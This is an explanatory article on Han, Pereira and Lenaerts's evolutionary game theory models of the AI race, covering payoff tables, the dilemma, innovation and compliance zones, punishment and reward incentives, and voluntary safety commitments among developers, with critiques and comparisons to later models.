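# Han, Pereira and Lenaerts on modelling the AI race with evolutionary game theory

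## The 2019 research agenda and its first race model

In an AI race, companies or states compete to be the first to build a powerful AI system, and each can move faster by doing less work on safety. Nobody has good data on how the competitors decide, so researchers have turned to mathematical models. In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (January 2019), Han, Pereira and Lenaerts proposed building such models with evolutionary game theory, which tracks how strategies spread through a population when its members copy whoever is doing well. They presented the paper in Honolulu at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, along with preliminary results from a small model of a race between two developers.

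The Anh Han was then at Teesside University in England, Luís Moniz Pereira at Universidade Nova de Lisboa, and Tom Lenaerts at two universities in Brussels. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, funded their work. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, listed Han's grant of US$224,747 as one of ten that Elon Musk had paid for. The project's abstract, which the institute published as *Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance in AI Race* (2023), already included a condition that shaped the later work, that incentives should secure safety "without undue restrictions that would slow down development".

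The authors use "bidding war" to describe the contest among businesses, research groups and governments to develop and deploy a transformative AI first, though their model involves no bidding. Vrije Universiteit Brussel, in its notice of the grant, pointed to heavy company investment and to the ambitions of China, Russia, France, Canada and the United States.

### The model they started from

Han, Pereira and Lenaerts found very little earlier modelling of AI races, and they discuss only one model directly. It comes from *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a 2013 technical report that became a journal article in 2016. In the model, each of several teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability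 that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

They then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's ability, including its own. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. The cut also raises the risk of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when safety equals μ/(en), and teams choose full safety once μ reaches en. With two bitter enemies (e = 1) and μ = 1, safety settles at one half and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five such teams, the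 chance of disaster rises to four in five.

If the two teams know their own abilities, or each other's, the chance of disaster in that example rises from one half to two thirds. A later paper, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, concludes that public information is dangerous only in highly decisive races, roughly those in which a small lead settles who wins.

Han and colleagues criticized Armstrong and colleagues' model because its teams choose once and never adapt after seeing how others fare, and because it includes no rewards or penalties. Both criticisms are fair, though Armstrong and colleagues had suggested a dynamic version in a footnote and had discussed merging teams and building trust as ways to lower the danger.

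Modellers had studied climate change and nuclear war far more than the AI race, but those models fit the race badly. Climate models often use the dilemma described in Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, in which a group must reach a common target or everyone risks losing everything, and each member would prefer that the others contribute. In an AI race the winner gains an advantage over the rest, and Han, Pereira and Lenaerts treat the risk as falling mainly on the team that skipped its precautions. Nuclear models fit badly for a related reason, since a nuclear power is not usually in direct danger from its own arsenal, while an AI developer may be in danger from its own system. Shulman (2011) had made a similar distinction between the danger of developing a technology and the danger of deploying it.

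Individual risk is a strong assumption, and Han, Pereira and Lenaerts do not keep to it throughout. In one passage of the agenda, a disaster makes every team lose the race, whereas in the model they worked out, only the winner loses. Neither version counts harm to people outside the race.

### Three directions for research

Han, Pereira and Lenaerts planned to build baseline models first. They wanted to know which behaviours emerge in a race and how the outcome changes when more teams join, when teams misjudge the risk of disaster, and when some teams are more capable than others. They thought a strong team might spend more on safety to protect a likely win, while a weak one might drop safety to catch up. They planned to start with two teams and an all-or-nothing choice about safety, then add more teams, degrees of precaution and honest mistakes, since a mistake could set off a long round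 of retaliation.

The agenda's next subject is peer incentives, which are rewards and punishments that developers give each other using their own resources. A team might punish a violator by refusing to share knowledge with it, or by spreading word of its conduct so that it cannot recruit. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts also mention cyber-attacks. Teams could reward a compliant team by sharing knowledge that helps it move faster. The researchers ask how such measures, alone or combined, affect compliance with a safety agreement between two teams. They also ask how to use them when there are many teams and only some have signed, and how to adjust them to the level of risk and to differences in ability.

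They already had a model of agreements to build on. In *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013) studied a one-off game in which a player can propose a deal beforehand, at some cost, and a partner who accepts and then cheats owes compensation. When the compensation was high enough, proposers did well as long as arranging the deal cost less than two thirds of the net benefit of cooperating. If they could insist on sharing the cost, the limit rose to twice the net benefit. The model assumes that cheats always pay the compensation. Rival AI developers may not, and in the agenda they plan to drop that assumption and let players decide after each round whether to punish or reward.

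Institutional incentives come from a body with its own budget and a view of the whole field. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts ask how these incentives affect compliance, separately and jointly, and how they combine with peer incentives. Their example is a shared pool of AI knowledge, algorithms and tools, like one in a European Union funding call. The institution gives compliant teams generous access and shuts violators out. They also ask when peer pressure alone is enough, because institutions are expensive and can over-regulate.

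One candidate policy came from *First carrot, then stick* by Chen, Sasaki and colleagues (2015). An institution with a limited budget rewards cooperators while they are few, then switches to punishing defectors once cooperation passes a threshold. At each stage the money is spent on a small group, so it has a large effect on each member. If reward and punishment are equally effective per unit spent, the best time to switch is when half the population cooperates. If punishment is more effective, the best time is earlier. This result is for a public goods game, in which people pay into a common pot and share the proceeds. The game has only two kinds of player and no finish line, so the policy may not carry over to a race. Han and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty, noting that the institution's budget problem is much harder when there are several kinds of strategy.

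### How strategies spread

Classical game theory works out what a player who reasons well will choose. Evolutionary game theory needs no such reasoning. Picture a population of 100 developers, each following a fixed strategy and earning the average of what that strategy gets in races against the others. From time to time a developer A compares itself with another, B, and copies B's strategy with probability

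1 / (1 + exp(−β(f_B − f_A)))

where f_A and f_B are their payoffs. This is the Fermi rule. The number β is the selection strength, which sets how much payoffs matter. At β = 0 copying is a coin toss. At β = 0.01, the value in the 2019 paper, a developer copies someone who earns 100 more with a probability of 73%, and someone who earns 100 less with a probability of 27%. Bad ideas sometimes spread.

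If developers only copied each other, they would all end up using the same strategy, and nothing could change after that. So a developer occasionally tries a different strategy at random, which biologists would call a mutation. The authors assume mutations are so rare that a new strategy either dies out or takes over before the next one appears. The population is therefore almost always uniform, and the payoffs determine the probabilities of moving from one uniform state to another. The long-run "frequency" of a strategy is the share of time the whole population spends using it. An 80% frequency for unsafe development means that all developers are unsafe 80% of the time, not that 80% of developers are unsafe at any given moment.

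For two strategies there is a shortcut, which Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, used in their follow-up to the agenda. Strategy A is risk-dominant over B if a lone A is more likely to take over a population of Bs than a lone B is to take over a population of As. In a large population this happens when

π(A,A) + π(A,B) > π(B,A) + π(B,B)

where π(A,B) is what A earns against B. In effect the test asks which strategy earns more when half the population plays each. The answer is the same at every selection strength. That is useful, because the long-run ranking of several strategies can change with β, as *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* demonstrates.

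### The race game

In each round of the race, a developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE costs c and moves the developer one step forward. UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it s steps, where s is greater than 1. The first developer to cover W steps wins a prize B, and developers who arrive together share it. The market also pays a benefit b in every round, which the two developers divide in proportion to their speeds. UNSAFE work has a probability p_fo of being detected in each round. If it is detected, customers shun the product and its developer earns nothing in that round. If the rival has escaped detection or played SAFE, it collects all of b.

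| Own move / rival's move | Payoff without detection | Payoff with detection |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE / SAFE | b/2 − c | b/2 − c |
| SAFE / UNSAFE | b/(s+1) − c | (1 − p_fo)·b/(s+1) + p_fo·b − c |
| UNSAFE / SAFE | s·b/(s+1) | (1 − p_fo)·s·b/(s+1) |
| UNSAFE / UNSAFE | b/2 | (1 − p_fo²)·b/2 |

The follow-up paper uses b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. With these values and no detection, SAFE earns 1 against SAFE and 0.6 against UNSAFE, while UNSAFE earns 2.4 against SAFE and 2 against UNSAFE. A developer looking only at this round would choose UNSAFE whatever its rival did. Two UNSAFE developers also earn more than two SAFE ones, because both pairs divide the same market but only the SAFE pair pays for safety. The round is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who both cheat end up worse off than two who both cooperate.

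Only frequent detection removes the incentive to play UNSAFE. At p_fo = 0.5, SAFE becomes the better response to an UNSAFE rival, with a payoff of 1.8 against 1.5, but UNSAFE is still the better response to a SAFE rival, with 1.2 against 1. UNSAFE loses that advantage only when p_fo exceeds about 0.58.

The other reason to take precautions is the setback risk, p_r. In the 2019 version, a winner that played UNSAFE in every round loses all its gains with probability p_r, and a winner that did so in half of them loses all its gains with probability p_r/2.

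Han and colleagues let three strategies compete. Always safe plays SAFE in every round, always unsafe plays UNSAFE in every round, and conditionally safe opens with SAFE and then copies the rival's last move. They average each strategy's earnings over the rounds of a race. When always unsafe meets always safe, it finishes in W/s rounds and takes the whole prize, which adds sB/W to its payoff per round. They then multiply its total payoff by 1 − p_r to allow for the setback. Always safe earns only its round payoffs. Two always safe developers share the prize, at B/2W each per round, and two always unsafe ones get sB/2W each, with their payoffs also multiplied by 1 − p_r.

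They ran this with b = 10, c = 1 and W = 100, for prizes of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 and speeds of 1.5 and 3. Always unsafe dominated the population when the setback risk was low, and the range of risk over which it dominated grew with both the prize and the speed. The paper shows this as curves, and applying the risk-dominance test to its payoffs gives approximate turning points, the setback risks above which each safe strategy beats always unsafe. These turning points use the paper's detection setting, p_fo² = 0.1, which means a detection chance of roughly one in three per round.

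| Strategy against always unsafe | B = 100 | B = 1,000 | B = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe, s = 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Conditionally safe, s = 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Always safe, s = 3 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Conditionally safe, s = 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

A 13% risk of losing everything is enough to favour safety when the prize is small and the gain in speed is modest. With the largest prize and the higher speed, imitation favours skipping precautions until that risk reaches 87%.

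### Why reciprocity fails

The rows for conditional safety are surprising because in the race this strategy does hardly better than unconditional safety, and in two of the six cases it clearly does worse. Conditional safety copies the other player's last move, which is a famously good strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Against a player who always cheats, it loses the first round and then cheats too, so the loss is negligible over a long game. Two players who both use it cooperate throughout.

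The reciprocator loses to an always unsafe rival, in the authors' words, "because of being nice initially". Playing SAFE in round one puts it s − 1 steps behind, and the gap never closes because both move at speed s from round two. With W = 100 and s = 1.5, the unsafe developer finishes after 66.7 rounds, when the reciprocator has covered 99.5 steps, and the reciprocator gets none of the prize. Retaliation can also lower its payoff per round. A developer that stays SAFE gains whenever its rival is caught, and at s = 1.5 it earns 4.9 per round, against 4.5 for one that has also turned UNSAFE.

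Han and colleagues concluded that reciprocity might not be enough to secure safety and that the race needed measures to control the speed of development. Within the model, this follows almost directly because speed wins the prize. But the model gives every SAFE developer the same speed. They point out that a large team with a big budget could play SAFE and still outrun a small team playing UNSAFE, and the large team would have much less reason to cut corners.

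The failure of reciprocity is also more delicate than the paper suggests. It requires progress to be free of chance, so that a lead of half a step in a hundred decides the race with certainty. If luck affected the pace of research, a lead that small would barely shift the odds, and the reciprocator could expect close to half the prize. Rounding matters too. If only whole rounds count, then at s = 1.5 the unsafe developer passes step 100 in round 67, the same round in which the reciprocator lands exactly on it, and under the game's rules they would share the prize. The same tie occurs at s = 3, in round 34. The paper's formulas avoid these ties by allowing a race to end partway through a round.

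The leader also has to take the whole prize. If a developer who finished half a step behind could still sell a nearly identical system to much of the market, it would lose little from its one careful round, and copying the rival would again be much like copying in the prisoner's dilemma.

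## 2019–2020: When an AI race needs regulation

A lead of half a step matters so much only because the prize is far larger than what developers earn along the way. In a long enough race, the prize averaged over all the rounds is tiny compared with the market's benefit in each round. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) therefore split the race game into two cases in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, written with Francisco Santos of the Universidade de Lisboa as a fourth author. They retitled the preprint *To Regulate or Not* when they revised it, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in November 2020.

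In an early race, the prize per round, B/W, is much larger than the round benefit, b, while in a late race it is much smaller. The paper's examples use a prize of 10,000 and a round benefit of 4. The prize is then worth 100 per round over 100 rounds, but only 0.01 per round over a million rounds.

The research agenda was about which behaviour spreads. This paper also compares that behaviour with the one that would leave the developers better off. It calls the developers' average payoff "social welfare", though this measure leaves out everyone else.

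### The early race

The table shows what a developer earns per round, averaged over a whole race, when nobody detects unsafe work. It uses B = 10,000, W = 100, b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5.

| Own strategy / rival's strategy | Average payoff per round | p_r = 0.2 | p_r = 0.6 | p_r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe / always safe | B/2W + b/2 − c | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Always safe / always unsafe | b/(s+1) − c | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
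| Always unsafe / always safe | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + sb/(s+1)) | 121.92 | 60.96 | 15.24 |
| Always unsafe / always unsafe | (1 − p_r)(sB/2W + b/2) | 61.6 | 30.8 | 7.7 |

At a setback risk of 0.6, a developer with a safe rival earns 60.96 by skipping precautions and 51 by taking them. With an unsafe rival, it earns 30.8 by skipping them and 0.6 by taking them. Skipping them earns more either way, so both developers skip them and get 30.8 each, when they could have had 51. At this level of risk the whole race is a prisoner's dilemma, although a single round is not. Han and colleagues use the term "dilemma zone" for the range where imitation leads to the worse outcome.

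At 0.2, two unsafe developers earn 61.6 each, more than two safe ones. Imitation again favours skipping precautions, but this time the developers gain from it. This is the innovation zone, and a rule requiring everyone to take precautions would lower each developer's payoff by 10.6 per round.

At a risk of 90%, the race is in the compliance zone, where safe development earns more and tends to spread through imitation. Two safe developers earn 51 each, and one that broke away would get only 15.24. But all-unsafe is also an equilibrium, because a developer that turned safe alone would drop from 7.7 to 0.6. With these numbers, it remains one until the risk passes 99%. A population stuck there gets out only because developers sometimes experiment and sometimes copy a rival that is doing worse. This eventually happens in the model, but an industry of four or five companies might wait a very long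 time for it, so it is too strong to say that this zone needs no regulation. Han and colleagues allow that speeding up the move to safety could be useful there.

The boundaries of the zones come from the same payoffs. Since the prize dwarfs everything else in an early race, drop b and c. Two safe developers then get B/2W each, and two unsafe ones get (1 − p_r)·sB/2W. All-safe pays more when

p_r > 1 − 1/s

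To find which strategy imitation favours, apply the risk-dominance test, which adds up what each strategy earns against both. A safe developer gets B/2W against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, which makes (1 − p_r)·3sB/2W in total. Safety is risk-dominant when

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

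The dilemma zone runs from 0.33 to 0.78 for s = 1.5 and from 0.67 to 0.89 for s = 3. Faster corner-cutting raises and narrows the zone, and the innovation zone below it grows. Both formulas hold for conditional safety too, since a reciprocator also loses the prize to an unsafe rival.

The innovation zone in an early race depends on averaging payoffs per round. Two unsafe developers win the same prize as two safe ones but finish in W/s rounds, so averaging makes their prize look s times as large. For example, finishing a twelve-month race in eight months makes the prize count as 50% larger. This is reasonable if the developers go straight into another similar race, but harder to defend if the prize is won only once. Comparing totals for the whole race gives B/2 for each safe developer and (1 − p_r)B/2 for each unsafe one, so all-safe has the higher payoff at any risk above zero and the innovation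 zone disappears. Safety becomes risk-dominant at a risk of two thirds, and everything below that is a dilemma.

### More developers

With N developers in the race, safe ones win a share of the prize only if all N are safe. One unsafe entrant takes everything. Averaged over the possible line-ups, a safe developer gets the prize share B/NW in one line-up out of N and nothing in the others. An unsafe developer shares the prize with however many other unsafe developers there are, so across the line-ups it collects the whole prize, half of it, a third and so on down to 1/N. These fractions add up to H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. Safety is therefore risk-dominant when

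p_r > 1 − 1/(N·H_N·s)

| Developers in the race | Risk above which imitation favours safety, s = 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.98 |

The lower boundary stays at 1 − 1/s, because N safe developers divide the prize in the same way as N unsafe ones. So the dilemma zone expands upwards until it covers nearly all of the compliance zone. This result depends on the winner taking everything, but not on averaging per round, since the five-developer threshold is still 0.91 when using totals for the whole race.

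### The late race

In a late race the prize hardly matters, so a reciprocator's one careful round against an unsafe rival costs it almost nothing.

With b = 4 and c = 1 again, and no detection, two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − p_r) each, so the safe pair earns more only when the risk p_r exceeds 0.5. A conditionally safe developer earns 1 against its own kind and almost 2 against an always unsafe developer, which earns 2(1 − p_r) against either type. Conditional safety is therefore risk-dominant when 1 + 2 > 4(1 − p_r), or when the risk exceeds 0.25.

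When the risk is between 0.25 and 0.5, the dilemma is reversed, and imitation favours safety although the developers would earn more if both were unsafe. At a risk of 0.4, for instance, two unsafe developers get 1.2 each and two safe ones get 1. In the revised paper, Han and colleagues concluded that in this zone "unsafe behaviour (speedy innovation) should be promoted to increase social welfare".

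They were more optimistic about late races in the July 2019 version, where they treated reciprocity as enough to keep development safe even with weak monitoring. They linked this to some researchers' view that distant AI needs no action. They added the call to promote risk-taking in the revision.

It depends on an odd feature of the payoffs. Against an unsafe rival, a reciprocator skips precautions in every round but the first, so by the paper's rule its setback risk over a long race should be close to p_r. Yet the payoff formulas multiply only the always unsafe developer's earnings by 1 − p_r, and the reciprocator keeps its 2 in full. This is probably because Han and colleagues allow a disaster only when somebody completes the race, which the reciprocator never does.

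If the reciprocator faces the same risk, the test becomes 1 + 2(1 − p_r) > 4(1 − p_r), which holds only when p_r > 0.5. All-safe starts to yield a higher payoff at the same threshold, so the reversed dilemma disappears.

The paper's appendix has a similar result. When a setback hits every developer in the race, the late dilemma zone shrinks and disappears. Han and colleagues present this as a gain in welfare, because imitation now lets developers take the risks that are worth taking. But judging from the arithmetic, the reversed dilemma seems to have existed because reciprocators could skip precautions without losing anything.

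Detection also produces a reversed dilemma. At a detection probability of 0.5, always safe is risk-dominant over always unsafe at every level of risk, even though two unsafe developers would earn more than two safe ones when the risk is below 0.33. Han and colleagues found that less monitoring raises welfare in the late dilemma zone. Even where the risk of a setback is high, welfare peaks at an intermediate level of monitoring. These findings include a caught developer's lost sales as a loss but leave out the benefit to customers who avoided an unsafe product.

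### Who bears the harm

A bigger gap in the welfare measure is that it omits any harm a setback does to people outside the race. The shared-risk appendix does not close this gap, since it spreads the harm only among the racers. It also tests very little for early races, where a safe developer facing an unsafe one earns only 0.6 per round. A shared disaster therefore takes almost nothing from the safe developer, and the thresholds hardly move.

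If outsiders instead lose k times as much as the unsafe developer in every setback, the lower early threshold becomes (1 − 1/s)/(1 + k) and the late one 0.5/(1 + k).

| Harm to outsiders, as a multiple of the developer's own loss | Early race: risk above which all-safe is better | Late race: risk above which all-safe is better |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Equal | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Nine times | 0.03 | 0.05 |

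Harm to outsiders doesn't affect which developers are imitated, so imitation still favours safety only when the risk is above 0.78 in the early race and 0.25 in the late one. If that harm equals the developer's own loss, 0.25 is also the level above which safety is better for society in the late race, so there is no longer a range in which risk-taking should be encouraged. If the harm is nine times as large, there is an ordinary dilemma between 0.05 and 0.25, where developers choose too little safety. The harm to outsiders may well be small for a faulty advertising tool, but it is most of the problem for the systems that make people worry about an AI race, so the case for encouraging risk-taking fails for those systems.

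Another simplification, that SAFE work never fails, favours safety. If careful developers also lost everything 10% of the time, the early dilemma zone for s = 1.5 would run from 0.40 to 0.80 instead of from 0.33 to 0.78, and more risk-taking would be worthwhile.

Han and colleagues offer the model as a baseline for an idealised race. They acknowledge that smaller disasters might happen before the race ends, and that unsafe work might lengthen the race by damaging trust. They point out that the most general kinds of AI may require winning several races. In the journal abstract, they add that belief in a race can have real consequences even if the race is imaginary.

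In later models the harm spreads more widely, and their conclusions differ. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of what humans can. As in the N-developer race game, adding firms increases both speed and danger. But once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. That cannot happen in the race game, where a developer that works unsafely earns nothing at worst.

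In an explanation published by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda says a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The shared-risk appendix to the 2020 paper relies on a similar mechanism, since a developer gains less from caution when a rival's disaster will hit it anyway. Han and colleagues counted the resulting risk-taking as an improvement, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues count it as a danger and consider mergers, binding commitments and a cautious public developer as remedies.

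Shared harm can also hold firms back. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms continuously adjust their speed, and a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible once AI capability gets ahead of safety. When the danger is low, the only equilibrium is for both to race. When it is moderate, racing and holding back are both equilibria, and when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. In the race game, by contrast, it was still an equilibrium for every firm to be unsafe at a 90% risk.

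Much of the difference seems to come from what a careful firm still has to lose. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep earning while they wait, and a firm that is behind can catch up while the leader pauses. The safe developer in Han, Pereira and Lenaerts's early race has already lost the prize, so it has little reason to care whether the race ends in disaster. Both models count only profits, though Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they cared about losses to society.

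The race game also treats speed and safety as a single decision, so inspectors who stop a developer from skipping precautions also slow it down. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the two. In an illustrative scenario, three laboratories race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Requiring each laboratory to use a quarter of its computing power for safety lowers the risk to 53.6%. Limiting all of them to the same share of computing power for capability research lowers it to 4.1% and lengthens the race to 69 months.

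Gan borrowed the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, so the figures are not forecasts, but they suggest that a model in which safety checks always slow the race will overestimate what those checks can do. Even Gan's common limit maximizes only the laboratories' payoff and leaves out losses to everyone else.

### Advice to regulators

The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, an early step towards the European Union's AI law, raised the question of which uses of AI need regulating. In The Conversation, a website where academics explain their research to the public, Han and his co-authors suggested using the length of an AI race as a guide, dividing races into short "sprints" and long "marathons". They argued that sprints should be regulated first, because developers who ignored safety always won them in the simulations. They thought marathons needed rules less urgently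 and that regulating them could stifle useful work, so a single rule would not suit every race.

This oversimplifies the paper. The model has a compliance zone, a dilemma zone and an innovation zone in both kinds of race, so a sprint may need no rules and a marathon may need some. The rules of the game also guarantee that unsafe developers win sprints, so this is not a finding of the simulations.

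Whether a race counts as late also depends on the size of the prize, not just the length of the race. Han, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development*, expected AGI to take very long, and gave self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as an example of something closer. But a prize of a billion spread over a million rounds is still worth 1,000 per round, far more than a round benefit of 4. If AGI is valuable enough, the race for it counts as early in this model, however far off it is.

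In the 2019 preprint, Han and colleagues warned that advertising AGI as imminent could speed up the race and reduce precautions. In the model, a shorter race raises the prize per round, so developers who believed the advertising would behave as if the race were short.

A regulator who knew the race's length and prize would still need to know the risk of a setback and how much speed developers gain by skipping precautions. Han and colleagues admit that these data are usually missing early in a technology's development, when the short races they want to regulate first would be under way. The figures for the early race give a rough idea of how much developers would lose if the regulator misjudged the risk. Requiring safety when the risk is really 0.2 lowers each developer's payoff by 10.6 per round, while leaving developers alone when it is really 0.6 lowers it by 20.2. A regulator who thought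 these two risks equally likely would do better to require safety, even considering only the developers' interests.

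## 2020–2022: Punishment, rewards, safety commitments and networks

A regulator who does not know the risk of a setback needs an incentive that promotes safety when the risk is high and does little damage when it is low. Between 2020 and 2022, Han and his co-authors tested several candidates, mostly in models of the early race. They let developers punish or reward each other and sign safety agreements, and they varied who competed with whom.

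### Slowing down unsafe rivals

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) added a punisher to the two-developer race. The punisher plays SAFE in every round. After its rival plays UNSAFE, it cuts the rival's speed by s_β in the next round and gives up s_α of its own speed to do so. In practice, punishing might mean reporting the rival to the authorities.

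Suppose the punishment costs both sides the same speed, so that s_α = s_β. The unsafe developer covers s steps in the first round, before any punishment, and s − s_α in each later round. It finishes after r = (W − s_α)/(s − s_α) rounds. It still wins, because the punisher has slowed down just as much, but the prize is now worth only B/r per round to it, down from sB/W. Dropping b and c as before, the punisher is risk-dominant when B/2W exceeds (1 − p_r)(sB/2W + B/r), which gives

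p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r)

The table applies this to a race with s = 1.5 and W = 100.

| Speed that each side loses | Rounds until someone wins | Risk above which imitation favours the punisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 99.5 | 0.72 |
| 0.75 | 132.3 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 198 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | Nobody ever wins | 0.33 |

At a loss of 0.75, the upper edge of the dilemma zone falls from 0.78 to 0.67. At 1, the punisher has stopped completely and its rival creeps forward half a step per round. At 1.5, neither moves, and the dilemma zone is gone. Han and colleagues therefore recommend slowing the rival as much as possible. (They also write that the condition is easier to meet when r is small, but this is a slip, since a longer race lowers the threshold.)

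This improvement depends on averaging payoffs per round. If payoffs were totalled over the whole race instead, the threshold would stay at two thirds until both developers came to a standstill.

Punishment changes the winner only if it slows the rival more than the punisher, by a difference of more than roughly s − 1, the speed that an unsafe developer gains by skipping precautions. If punishment slows the punisher by s_α = 0.3 and its rival by s_β = 1, the punisher moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5. The punisher finishes after 142 rounds and takes the whole prize, which brings its payoff to about 72 per round, while the unsafe developer gets less than 2. Adding each strategy's payoff against its own kind brings the totals to 123 for the punisher and 79 for the unsafe developer, even if skipping precautions carries no risk.

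Han and colleagues call this over-regulation because imitation now favours safety even in the innovation zone. This is a loss only by the model's narrow measure of welfare.

Punishment doesn't permanently eliminate unsafe development, either. When everyone develops safely, punishers and always-safe developers behave identically and earn the same, so the population can drift from one strategy to the other. Once nobody punishes, unsafe developers take over again in the dilemma zone, until punishers displace them.

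In this model, only safe developers can interfere with a rival, and only when the rival is unsafe. Han and colleagues mention that a company might also slow a competitor for selfish reasons, for instance with a cyber-attack, but they leave this out. The omission matters most when punishment sets the punisher back a little and the target a lot. An attack that sets its user back by 0.3 and its target by 1 would help an unsafe developer win too.

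### Speeding up safe ones

A rewarder also plays SAFE in every round. When its rival has played SAFE, it raises the rival's speed by s_β at a cost of s_α to its own, perhaps by lending staff. Two rewarders therefore move at 1 + s_β − s_α, and a rewarder is risk-dominant over an always unsafe developer when

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s)

If helping slows the helper by as much as it speeds up the recipient, the threshold stays at 0.78 for s = 1.5, whereas punishment that slowed both developers equally had lowered it. In an example from the paper, with s_α = 1.5 and s_β = 3, the threshold falls to 0.44. But two careful developers then move at 2.5 steps per round, well above the 1.5 of a developer who skips precautions, and few companies could help each other that much.

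Rewarders stay rare because an always safe developer accepts their help and gives none. In the same example, two rewarders racing each other earn 126 each per round. An always safe developer racing against a rewarder moves four steps per round, wins the whole prize and earns 401. A population of rewarders therefore soon turns into a population of always safe developers.

Rewarders can still take over from unsafe developers at levels of risk where always safe developers can't, and always safe developers then take over from the rewarders. In the dilemma zone, unsafe developers eventually return and the cycle starts again. Han and colleagues found that reward reduced unsafe development more than punishment did only when rewarders gave up a lot to help and the recipients gained much more than the rewarders lost.

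In the innovation zone, always safe developers replace rewarders, and unsafe developers then replace them, so risk-taking survives. Han and colleagues count this as an advantage over punishment. But they define the zone by comparing always safe with always unsafe developers, which leaves out a better outcome that generous rewards make possible. Two unsafe developers earn at most 77 each, even with no risk, whereas two rewarders earn 126 each. Developers would do best if they all rewarded each other, but free-riding prevents this.

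When punishers and rewarders share a population, punishers accept rewards without returning them and so displace the rewarders. The results then closely resemble those for punishment alone.

Han and colleagues advise governments to prefer rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medicines. This makes sense if the main danger of a mistake is excessive caution. If a setback also harms outsiders, failing to stop unsafe development could easily be the worse mistake. Their own results also favour punishment over most of the dilemma zone.

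### Promising to be safe

Punishing every unsafe developer, whatever the risk, leads to over-regulation. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues limited punishment to unsafe developers who had promised to be safe. Before a race, the two developers can agree to play SAFE throughout, and each pays a cost to commit. The agreement stands only if both accept. A developer who refuses can skip precautions without being punished.

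The model has five strategies. The table gives them descriptive names, with the paper's abbreviations in brackets.

| Strategy | Commits? | Move if both have committed | Move if there is no agreement | Punishes a broken promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing committer (PS) | Yes | SAFE | UNSAFE | Yes |
| Plain committer (AS-in) | Yes | SAFE | UNSAFE | No |
| False committer (AU-in) | Yes | UNSAFE | UNSAFE | No |
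| Open risk-taker (AU-out) | No | – | UNSAFE | No |
| Uncommitted safe developer (AS-out) | No | – | SAFE | No |

Han and colleagues calculated how often each strategy prevails for s = 1.5, with efficient punishment (s_α = 0.3, s_β = 1) and with inefficient punishment (s_α = s_β = 1). In both cases, open risk-takers prevailed at low risk, in the innovation zone. Punishing committers prevailed in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and uncommitted safe developers in the rest of that zone and in the compliance zone. There was less unsafe development in the dilemma zone with efficient punishment, and some false committers survived when punishment was inefficient.

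The results were worse when developers could not choose whether to commit and anyone who played UNSAFE could be punished. Efficient punishment then suppressed risk-taking in much of the innovation zone, and inefficient punishment left unsafe development common in much of the dilemma zone.

Much of the improvement comes from committers playing UNSAFE against a rival who refuses to commit. When a committer meets an open risk-taker, both play UNSAFE and earn the same amount. The two strategies differ in how much each earns against its own kind, so imitation favours committers whenever two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones. If the cost of committing is ignored, this happens when the risk is above 1 − 1/s, the lower edge of the dilemma zone. Between these two strategies, commitment therefore removes the dilemma without any punishment.

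This also fixes the weakness of reciprocity in the early race, because a committer learns its rival's intentions from the refusal before the race begins, rather than from a damaging first round. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which plain committers play SAFE against everyone. Safety hardly changed, presumably because punishing committers still played UNSAFE against anyone who refused.

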